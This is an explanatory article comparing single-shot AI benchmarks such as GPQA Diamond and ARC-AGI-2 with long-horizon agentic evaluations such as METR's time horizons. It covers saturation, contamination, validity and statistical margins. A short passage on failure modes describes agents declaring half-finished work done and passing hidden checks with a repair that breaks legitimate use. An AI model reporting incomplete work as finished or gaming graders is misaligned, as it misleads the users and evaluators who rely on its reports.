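# Single-Shot Benchmarks and Sustained Agentic Work as Measures of AI Capability

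## Two ways of testing what an AI model can do

Developers and outside testers measure AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with a rule for scoring the result. For most of the history of language models, a benchmark was a list of questions, and a program compared the model's answers with a key. People still rank models this way. Two of the best-known lists are GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, and ARC-AGI-2, which contains abstract puzzles on coloured grids. In the past few years, testers have also begun to give models whole pieces of work, such as repairing a program or training a small neural network, and to score the finished product.

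### Terms

A *single-shot test* gives the model a self-contained question and scores only its final answer. It is called single-shot because the model has no contact with an environment, so it cannot open a file, run an experiment or find out that its first idea failed. The model may still reason at length before answering.

An *agent* is a model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, sees the result, and repeats until it stops or someone stops it. A language model alone only turns text into more text, so the loop needs software around it, called the *harness* (often "scaffold"). The harness supplies the tools, passes the model's commands to a computer, stores notes when the record grows too long, and may order a retry after an error. An agent's score therefore reflects both the harness and the model, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals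 for AI agents* explains.

A *long-horizon task* needs many dependent steps, usually hours or more of skilled human work. The dependence matters as much as the number of steps. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, points out in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could take one each. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. The hours refer to human working time, and an agent that succeeds is usually several times faster. Horizon length also differs from context length, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) observes that a harness can fit a long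 task into a short context by summarising repeatedly, though it may lose something important.

A *verifiable task* is one whose result a program can check quickly. Writing code qualifies if there is a good set of tests for it. So does finding a formal proof, which may take years, though checking it may take only seconds. Writing a market analysis does not qualify, although an experienced reader can tell a good one from a bad one.

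### A question and a day's work

Here is an invented question in the style of GPQA, though easier to look up than a real one:

> A hydrogen atom sits in a weak magnetic field. Taking account of the electron's spin but ignoring the spin of the nucleus, into how many distinct lines does the light from the 2p → 1s transition split? (A) 3 (B) 6 (C) 8 (D) 10

The answer is D. A student who forgets about spin gets 3, and one who counts only the upper of the two levels that 2p splits into gets 6.

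The model receives those few lines, perhaps with an instruction about how to format its reply, and can think for as long as the tester's budget allows. It passes if it answers D. It can fail because it doesn't know the physics or because it miscounts. It can also reach the right answer without a sound derivation, by guessing blindly (which works one time in four), by having seen the question in its training data, or by reasoning badly and still arriving at D. All of these earn the same point as a sound derivation.

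Suppose an online shop occasionally charges a customer twice, and a competent engineer new to the code would need about a day to find and fix the cause. The agent receives a short bug report, a copy of the shop's code and a command line. It may read files, search the logs, write a small test that reproduces the double charge, change the code and run everything again, up to some limit on time or text. The testers then judge the final program by running checks that the agent has not seen. To pass, the program must no longer charge customers twice, and everything else must still work.

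In an interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR researcher David Rein described a stranger, real task of this length. The agent gets a neural network whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, are in scrambled order, and it must repair them. Machine-learning engineers need roughly eight hours to do decently well on tasks of this kind.

A day's work can go wrong in many more ways. The agent may settle on the wrong cause in the first ten minutes and build on it. Chen and his co-authors list other typical failures: losing track of an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished job done, and drifting away from the original goal. In the shop, an agent might end the double charges by blocking any second attempt to pay, which would stop customers whose connection dropped from buying anything. If the hidden checks do not cover that case,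 the repair passes.

The test itself can also be flawed. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, which found that some instructions omitted where to save a script even though the checks required it to be in one particular place. In another benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the scoring rule counted this as a failure. Such complications are one reason NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing institutes, excludes agent evaluations from its guidance on automated testing. The network notes that many of the same practices apply to agents, but that testers must also deal with reliability, harness design and the set-up of the sandbox, the sealed-off computer in which the agent works.

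### What can make a score misleading

Most problems with AI benchmarks have a counterpart in the written test that learner drivers in many countries take before they drive alone.

A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the leading models score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them, as when every student gets 49 or 50 out of 50. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring saturation as exp(−(Δ/SE)²), where Δ is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores and SE is the standard error of that gap. A gap of half a standard error gives 0.78, which the paper classes as high saturation, and a gap of two standard errors gives 0.02, which it classes as low. Of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more.

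The formula behind that count treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100, which makes crowding easier to find. It also registers crowding at any level, so a test on which all the leading models do equally badly can get a high saturation score too. The researchers call this stagnation, and concede that it is often hard to tell from saturation. Saturation is not always a defect, because on a good test it may mean that models have mastered the skill.

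*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data, which means the model may have memorised the answers. Test makers can keep questions private to prevent this, but Akhtar and colleagues found private tests about as saturated as public ones. A possible explanation is that developers can train for a familiar style of question without seeing the questions. The sample included only four private tests, too few to settle the matter.

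*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A written driving test, for example, may measure memory for road signs more than driving ability. *Predictive validity* is the degree to which a score forecasts performance on something else that matters. The driving test would have some predictive validity if learners with high marks had fewer accidents in their first month on the road. A test can have predictive validity without much construct validity. If marks on the written test did forecast accidents, an insurer could use them without knowing what ability the test measures.

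Benchmark makers often answer neither question. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), which uses GPQA as its main example, treats a high score as much better evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice science questions than that it can reason in general. It found no evidence of predictive validity in GPQA's original paper, because no one had compared scores with later performance on specialised assessments.

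### Short or long, static or interactive, graded by a program or by people

Exam questions differ from real work in three ways, which are often treated as a single difference. Some tests resemble exam questions in some of these ways and real work in others.

| Task | Working time for a person | Does the model act in an environment? | Who or what grades the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science question of the GPQA kind | Minutes to an hour | No | A program, using an answer key |
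| Open mathematical problem, answered with a formal proof | Months or years | No | A proof-checking program |
| Puzzle game of the ARC-AGI-3 kind | Minutes | Yes | A program |
| Short story on a set theme | Hours | No | Readers |
| The double-charging fault | A day | Yes | A program, using hidden checks |
| Freelance project from the Remote Labor Index | Hours to days | Yes | Human judges |

ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to ARC-AGI-2, requires the player to discover the rules of a small game by playing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's score on it as 99.9%, so interaction alone does not keep a test hard. The Remote Labor Index consists of real projects from freelancing platforms, and people compare the AI's work with a professional's. Epoch AI, a research group that builds and analyses benchmarks, contrasts it in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) with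 MirrorCode, where the model must write a large software package from scratch but in a highly structured setting. Epoch also mentions a real café that an AI agent owns and operates, for which there is no answer key.

The best choice of test depends on which of these differences matters. If models fail because tasks are long, failures should increase with the number of steps, regardless of who grades the work. If they fail because they have to act and respond, a ten-minute interactive test might reveal most of the problem at a fraction of the cost of a longer one. If the main issue is grading, a week-long programming task with hidden checks shares a weakness with a multiple-choice exam, because both leave out whatever a program cannot score.

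METR found that agents score substantially lower when their work is graded as a whole rather than by an algorithm alone. One possible reason is that, as METR (2026) notes, anything a program can grade can also serve as a training exercise. Developers train models heavily on such exercises, so it is hard to build an automatically graded test that does not overstate their ability at least a little. METR's own tasks lean towards software partly because, as Rein told AXRP, software is much easier to check automatically than, say, fiction.

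In Bean and colleagues' review of published benchmarks, 81% relied at least partly on exact matching against a correct answer and 13% on human ratings, while fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. The review stops at 2024, so it omits most of the recent agent benchmarks. Some testers now have a second language model grade answers against a written list of criteria. This is cheaper than paying experts and can be used for open-ended work, but Anthropic advises checking such graders against human judgement.

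### From curated questions to unsupervised work

Suppose that model A beats model B on curated questions. What may one infer about the work each would do unsupervised?

Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* compared the two leading models of September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 95% to 90% on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark. Fable led by 1662 points to 1562 on AA-Briefcase, which tests agents on professional work. A buyer who chose by ARC-AGI-2 score would therefore have picked the model that did worse on AA-Briefcase. But Astra also led by 41.4% to 31.4% on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of business processes, so the comparison doesn't support a general rule that models better at puzzles are worse at agentic work. The five-point gap on ARC-AGI-2 may also mean little, because both scores are near the maximum.

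Rein has worked on both kinds of test, first as lead author of GPQA and later on long tasks at METR. Rein also co-wrote *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which rates models by how long a task takes a human, on the grounds that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores remains unclear. In the AXRP interview, recorded in September 2025, Rein called models "geniuses in some sense" that were "kind of idiots still", saying they could solve olympiad mathematics but then fail at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, recalls in *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, a transcript from The Transcript Desk, that a few years ago models scored at PhD level on benchmarks but were little help with anything in practice.

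Models have improved a great deal since, but the complaint persists. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what the user wanted, though this is one user's harsh judgment.

Researchers give three broad answers to the question. The first is that short tests measure one general ability, so a model that leads on them will usually lead at longer work too. The main evidence for this is the strong correlation Epoch AI reports between scores on quite different benchmarks. The second is that sustained work needs abilities that short tests leave out, such as keeping to a plan, remembering earlier decisions and noticing one's own mistakes. The third is that benchmarks of long tasks are also misleading, because their tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and easy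 to score, unlike the work in most jobs.

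## How GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 were built and exhausted

GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 were designed to measure nearly opposite things. GPQA Diamond's questions require knowledge that most clever people outside the field cannot put together in half an hour with a search engine, while ARC-AGI-2's tasks require almost no knowledge. The leading models now come close to full marks on both.

### Questions that resist a web search

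David Rein and seven colleagues published GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in 2023 for research on scalable oversight, according to LabIndex, a catalogue of benchmarks. Scalable oversight is the problem of how people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. Studying it requires questions with a known right answer that the supervisor cannot find alone. GPQA questions must therefore be too hard for a capable person with full access to the web, who stands in for the future overseer.

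A specialist in biology, physics or chemistry wrote each GPQA question with four possible answers. A second specialist in the same field tried to answer it and gave comments, and the writer could then revise it once. Another specialist then tried the question, as did three skilled people from outside the field, who could search the web freely. A researcher who helped make GPQA describes the budget in a post on New York University's website. It allowed roughly 30 minutes for writing, 15 for each specialist and 20 for each outsider, or two hours per question at almost $100 an hour. Large bonuses for correct answers encouraged the outsiders to persist, and they spent over 35 minutes on average. The whole project cost about $120,000, not counting the researcher's own salary.

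The specialists agreed with the question's writer 65% of the time and the outsiders 34%, while blind guessing would give 25%. The makers then read the specialists' answers that disagreed and found that in a quarter of them the specialist had admitted or described a mistake. Counting that quarter of the 35% as agreement adds about 9 points, for a total of 74%. The other 26% could be bad questions, or good questions that a specialist got wrong without noticing.

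The published benchmark has 448 questions, 198 of which make up the Diamond subset (*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, 2026). For a question to enter Diamond, both specialists had to answer it correctly, although according to the NYU site, one correct answer was enough if the other specialist had made a clear mistake. At least two of the three outsiders also had to get it wrong (*GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI).

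These filters change what the human scores mean. Diamond includes only questions that at most one of three outsiders answered correctly, so outsiders cannot average more than 33% on it, whatever their ability. Removing the questions that both specialists got wrong also raises the specialists' average, which LabIndex gives as 81.3%. If that figure averages over both specialists, one of the two was wrong on more than a third of the Diamond questions.

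The 65% and 34% therefore come from the wider pool, which includes questions that the makers later threw out. People often attach them to Diamond anyway, as the testing company Artificial Analysis does in the first line of its page *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. The mix-up affects claims that models have overtaken PhDs. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 73% on Diamond in Vals AI's tests, which is above 65% but below 81%. Even the 81% figure isn't an independent baseline, because the same people's answers decided which questions went in. A fair comparison would need specialists who had played no part in the selection.

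### Puzzles that need almost no knowledge

ARC-AGI-2 descends from a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so a test of it should reward what a system can work out rather than what it has already learned. In each puzzle, the solver sees several pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must find the rule, apply it to a new grid and draw the entire result.

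Here is a small invented example. The numbers stand for colours, with 0 as the black background.

```
Example 1           Example 2           Test
1 5 0     1 0 0     2 0 0     2 0 0     2 0 0     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0     5 0 0  →  0 0 5     0 5 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 5 0     0 0 0     0 0 0     5 0 0     ? ? ?
```

The 5 drops to the bottom in the first example and slides to the right-hand edge in the second. The only other difference is the number in the corner, which seems to set the direction, with 1 for down and 2 for right. In the test grid, both 5s should end up in the right-hand column, one in the middle row and one in the bottom row. A solver who concluded only that things fall from the first example would leave them side by side along the bottom.

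Real puzzles are much larger, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe one in which the colour of a shape's outline determines which side to stack it on, much as the corner does above. In another, a key made of rectangles with holes shows which colour to paint each shape, based on how many holes it has. Other puzzles require applying several rules at once, or building up a picture in which each step depends on the one before. They require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist, simple counting and basic geometry, which children typically have before they are four.

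ARC-AGI-2 was a response to weaknesses in the first version. In a 2020 competition, the best entry solved only 20% of the hidden puzzles, but 49% were solved by at least one entry, mostly through brute-force search over possible programs. Organisers had also used the same 100 hidden puzzles in four competitions and given out an estimated 10,000 scores on them, each of which revealed a little about what worked. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 "semi-private" puzzles, which the organisers use to test commercial models, and another 120 that they keep fully private. Average human success rates across its puzzle sets differ by no more than one percentage point.

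To establish that people could solve the puzzles, the makers tested 407 members of the public in 90-minute sessions in a conference room. They paid $115 to $150 a session, plus $5 for each correct solution. The participants made 13,405 attempts and succeeded in 62% of them, typically in a little over two minutes. Occupation, programming skill and mathematical background had no clear relationship with success, as one would hope in a test that does not depend on learning. GPQA, by contrast, was designed so that success depends heavily on a person's field.

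The claim that humans score 100% on ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two people solved each puzzle in the final test sets, not that any one person solved them all. The Decoder, a news site, reported a human average of 60% at launch. In the final paper, people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when the results are averaged puzzle by puzzle. As with GPQA, the makers had dropped the puzzles that too few people could solve, which raises the human figures.

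Solvers may make two attempts at each test grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the benchmark, lists the scores of commercial models in a running table, *Results*, and also publishes each system's cost per puzzle. Cost matters because a developer can raise a score by spending more on computing power. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 reached 88% on the original puzzles at an estimated $20,000 each. When ARC-AGI-2 came out, OpenAI's o1-pro scored 1% at $200 a puzzle, according to eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*. The human panel cost $17 a puzzle.

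### From near chance to near the ceiling

When GPQA appeared, GPT-4 answered 39% of Diamond questions correctly, 14 points better than guessing. ARC-AGI-2 was harder for models at first. When it launched on 24 March 2025, language models without extended reasoning scored 0% and reasoning models scored in the single digits (ARC Prize, 2025). The best score two months later was 3%, effectively a failure because Chollet and colleagues regarded anything under 5% as noise.

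The table lists some of the best-known models by release date. The GPQA scores come from Vals AI, except for GPT-4's, which dates from GPQA's release, and GPT-6 Astra's, which comes from Artificial Analysis. The ARC-AGI-2 scores come from ARC Prize and are for the semi-private puzzles.

| Model | Released | GPQA Diamond | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 39% | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50% | |
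| o1 | December 2024 | 73% | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 84% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 95% | 92.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 96.3% | 95.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | | 95.8% |

Scores on GPQA took about two years to rise from 39% to above 90%, and scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to above 90% in fourteen months. Part of the ARC-AGI-2 gain came from outside the big laboratories. A company called Poetiq built a harness that made Gemini 3 Pro check and refine its answers, which raised the score from 31% to 54% and the cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. By July 2026 that expense was no longer necessary. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called GPT-5.6's cost per puzzle negligible.

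Scores in the open competition lagged far behind. Entrants' programs have no internet access and get twelve hours to solve 240 puzzles on four modest graphics processors. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 winner scored 24% on the private set, when the $700,000 grand prize required 85%. The winning program cost only about $0.20 a puzzle, however.

*RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?*, a May 2026 essay by a researcher at Epoch AI, calls GPQA "clearly saturated" and the usual benchmark design obsolete. That design uses text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in a few hours. The essay proposes giving up at least one of these features, for example by using pictures or by accepting answers that only people can judge. In an informal trial at Epoch, staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models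 which step of the manual first used each one. The best models scored around 40%.

The Vals AI table supports the verdict on GPQA. On 1 September 2026 its leader was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a preview model from February, at 95.45%. None of the newer models in the table had scored higher, including Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 93.43%, the same as Google's much cheaper Gemini 3.6 Flash. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new releases.

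ARC-AGI-2 has stopped separating the leaders too, but it still separates the models just behind them. These six models all score between 92.9% and 95.2% on GPQA Diamond:

| Model | GPQA Diamond (Vals AI) | ARC-AGI-2 (ARC Prize) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.2% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.4% | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.4% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.4% | 60.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.9% | 60.4% |
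| Grok 4.5 | 92.9% | 52.6% |

A gap of two points on GPQA Diamond becomes forty on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 may measure some deeper ability that GPQA misses. The larger gap could also arise because some developers trained harder on puzzles of this kind, or because the two testers let the models think for different lengths of time. The table does show that a model can nearly exhaust GPQA and still score far below the leading models on another single-shot test.

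### Why the leaders cannot be ranked

A model that scores 93% on GPQA Diamond answers 184 of the 198 questions correctly. If we treat the 198 questions as a sample from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error is √(0.93 × 0.07 / 198), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 3.6 points, so the model's success rate on questions of this type could plausibly be anywhere from 89.4% to 96.6%. The first 29 models in Vals AI's table, from ten-month-old models to the newest releases, all have scores in that range.

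Running the test repeatedly does not solve the problem. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, which averages out variation in a model's answers between runs, but every run uses the same 198 questions.

Comparing two models directly is somewhat more precise, because they answer the same questions and only those that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. Suppose one model gets 188 right and another 184, with eight questions that only the first answers correctly and four that only the second does. If a fair coin decided which model got each of those twelve questions right, the split would be at least that uneven about 39% of the time. A lead of two percentage points is therefore compatible with no difference in ability.

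ARC-AGI-2 has fewer items than GPQA Diamond, so its margin of error is slightly wider, about 3.9 points for a score of 95% on 120 puzzles. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 led Claude Fable 5.2 by 95.8% to 93.8%, a difference of two to three puzzles.

Besides sampling error, test settings and answer formatting can change a score. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch attributed the difference to test settings but could not say which ones, because testers often do not publish their prompts. Some weaker models scored around 15%, far below chance, because they wrote their answers in the wrong format and the grading program gave them no credit. A later Epoch comparison, which covered only one model per developer, found that most developers' figures matched its own. For Gemini 2.5 Pro,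 Google reported 86.4% and Epoch measured 84.8%, well within the margin of error.

### Faulty questions, leaked answers and practice

GPQA Diamond's maker estimated on the NYU site that between 74% and 100% of its questions have a sound answer, and guessed that the true figure was near the top of that range. The estimate is uncertain because specialists may have agreed with a question's writer for the wrong reasons. LabIndex reports a later estimate by Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions may be invalid.

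*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used item response theory to look for faults. This statistical method from educational testing estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's characteristics from the pattern of answers across many test-takers. A question looks suspicious if the stronger models converge on an answer other than the official one, as they did on 6 of the 165 Diamond questions analyzed. The official answers to those six may be wrong, or the models may have been misled by the wrong options, which GPQA's writers designed to look plausible. The audit had no specialists to determine which.

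If 8% of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions are faulty, some recent scores are higher than expected. A model that answered the roughly 182 sound questions correctly and guessed on the other 16 would get about 186 right, or 94%. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, or about 191 right. The 8% estimate may be too high, or the model may have memorised some answers. It may also have predicted the intended answers to faulty questions, a possibility the maker foresaw. One physics question in GPQA misuses a term and contains an error in a formula, yet a physicist who contacted the maker could still tell which option the writer had in mind. On this view, models past a certain score improve mainly by getting better at guessing question writers' mistakes, which is hardly the skill people have in mind when they quote the score.

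Memorisation is hard to rule out because GPQA is public. Epoch AI warns that models may have been trained on the questions, and it puts its own test logs behind a bot check to avoid making this more likely.

ARC-AGI-2 is better protected against leaked answers, but testing a commercial model still means sending the semi-private puzzles to its developer's servers, which Chollet and colleagues accept carries some risk. In their report on the 2025 competition, they worried more about models becoming familiar with ARC through training, which secrecy cannot prevent. Their test software gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think each puzzle as rows of numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colours. In its reasoning, the model wrote of green for 3 and magenta for 6, the colours ARC uses. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training and recognised the format from the numbers alone.

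Each hidden puzzle has its own rule, so a model that recognises the format must still work out the answer. Practice on similar puzzles can help, and the winning team in 2025 made heavy use of artificially generated ones. The report argues that a model can "overfit" even a secret test this way, if it has studied enough public puzzles and the hidden ones resemble them closely enough. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether developers had done this on purpose or how many points it had added. They considered the models' progress partly genuine, because pure memorisation would not have solved any new puzzles.

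Such practice doesn't matter if ARC-AGI-2 is only meant to test whether a model can work out a new rule for a coloured grid, but it is a serious problem if the test is meant to measure intelligence as Chollet defines it. A high score after extensive practice is weak evidence of how efficiently the model would learn a skill it had not practised. GPT-5.6's results in July 2026 gave some support to this concern, with 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, although GPT-6 Astra closed most of that gap within two months.

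### What a near-perfect score still shows

A low score on either test is still informative. In November 2026 Thinking Machines, a US developer, released a small model called Inkling 2 Mini that scored 49.3% on ARC-AGI-2, which is so far behind the leaders that the margin of error doesn't matter. Both tests are also cheap and quick to run. Most of the leading models in Vals AI's table take between ten seconds and four minutes to answer a GPQA question, so a developer can use the test to check that a new version has not become worse.

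For the strongest models, a high score is useful mainly for ruling out explanations when they fail at other work. An Epoch AI essay argues that reasoning tests are still worth keeping because an agent may fail at a long task when it can't reason through a problem along the way. If a model with 96% on GPQA Diamond fails at a chemistry project, weak graduate-level chemistry is probably not the reason. The model may have misread the request, lost track of its results or trusted a bad measurement, and a four-option question wouldn't reveal any of these faults. Strong models also still have unexpected gaps in their reasoning. The same essay notes that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly failed one question from a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, although it was something of a trick question that people also get wrong.

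ARC-AGI-2 supports the narrower conclusion that AI systems are no longer generally unable to combine several unfamiliar rules in a small, fully visible problem. In early 2025, its makers thought that progress on such puzzles would take new ideas, and models could solve almost none of them. Models now solve nearly all of them. However, the puzzle format helps the solver a lot, because the solver knows that there is a rule, that the examples are correct and that everything relevant is on the screen.

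GPQA remains more useful for its original purpose than for ranking models. It was designed to provide questions on which a system might know more than the person checking its answers. In 2023, human specialists had to stand in for that system. A model that scores 96% can now take their place, and a capable non-specialist with a web browser would still struggle to tell which 4% of its answers are wrong.

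## How performance on long tasks is measured

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a human. It has no fixed maximum, whereas scores on GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 cannot exceed 100%.

### From timed tasks to a curve

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, nearly all of them software work and all scored by a program. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names. Another 97 take from a minute to 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems with a set length of eight hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing financial trades by a factor of about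 30 without losing any of its functions.

Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average then made timed attempts at most of the tasks. Their 800 or so attempts took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one engineer finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the time themselves.

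Each agent attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues recorded every attempt as a success or a failure, using a threshold based on human performance where a task produced a graded score. For each agent, they then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for probabilities:

```
p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))
```

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time t. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

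Suppose an agent succeeds in 77% of its attempts at half-hour tasks and 23% of its attempts at eight-hour tasks. The formula becomes a straight line if we use the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1−p)), which are +1.21 for 77% and −1.21 for 23%. Going from half an hour to eight hours takes four doublings, and the log-odds fall by 2.42, so β is about 0.6. The log-odds reach zero after two doublings, so the 50% horizon is two hours. The log-odds for 80% are 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/0.6, or 2.3, doublings below two hours, which is about 24 minutes.

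A gap of that size is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The logistic curve is a statistical convenience, and other curves are possible. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), for example, explains the same data with a constant rate of failure.

### What a two-hour horizon means

METR describes a model's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour the model can replace with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of human work, not to how long the agent runs.

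An agent with a two-hour time horizon can do some two-hour tasks almost every time and others almost never, rather than having an even chance on each, and the horizon doesn't show which tasks are which. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found this pattern when they reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. If human time were all that mattered and each attempt were independent, a model's repeated attempts at the same task would all have had the same result in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. Running an agent again after a failure therefore often won't help.

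The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar, since unreliability is the main problem with generative AI. METR replies that a 99% horizon would be very hard to measure, because it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. For example, the invented agent above would have a 99% horizon of under 40 seconds if its curve held that far out. Marcus's point still limits what one can conclude from the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is a better guide for anyone who cannot easily check the agent's work.

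Marcus also points out that the tasks cover only software. The method does not automatically transfer to other fields, because it works only if the time a task takes humans is a good predictor of how hard it is for the model. Nguyen and Fithian found that it is a good predictor on METR's software tasks overall. But they also report that when METR tried the method on questions about videos, human time had little connection with the models' success, so a time horizon for video would mean very little.

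### Whose working time

METR times people who know the field but are new to the particular code. In a small trial, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some problems from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. At that rate, a job that takes a newcomer two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A manager deciding whether to give a job to an agent should therefore estimate how long it would take a competent new hire rather than the person who wrote the code.

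The timings also rest on little data. In the two sets of longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, and METR averages only the successes. If slower engineers tend to give up, the recorded times are too short. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between engineers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The writer Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark reveals almost nothing of substance, partly because METR based its results on a very small and biased sample of its own peers.

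These errors affect the level of the horizons much more than their growth. If every recorded time were half what it should be, correcting the times would double every model's horizon but leave the growth rate unchanged. In all of ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, though this is untested. If so, the long tasks are longer than they appear, and horizons have grown faster than METR's chart indicates.

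### The trend since 2019

Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fitted a straight line. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. On the fitted line, horizons doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). The researchers were more confident in the slope than in any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise all the models' horizons together.

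In January 2026, METR published a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR also removed or repaired tasks that had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes. The changes moved individual horizons considerably:

| Model | Year of release | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval (1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
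| GPT-4 (March version) | 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| o3 | 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min – 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min – 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min – 12 h 9 min |

With METR's new tasks, time horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so growth looked faster. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones. The choice of starting year makes an even bigger difference. METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019 is 196 days, which means growth of about 3.6 times a year. A doubling time of 131 days means about 7 times a year, and 89 days about 17 times. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*,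 a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates tenfold annual growth. The evidence for exponential growth is good, but the current rate is much less certain.

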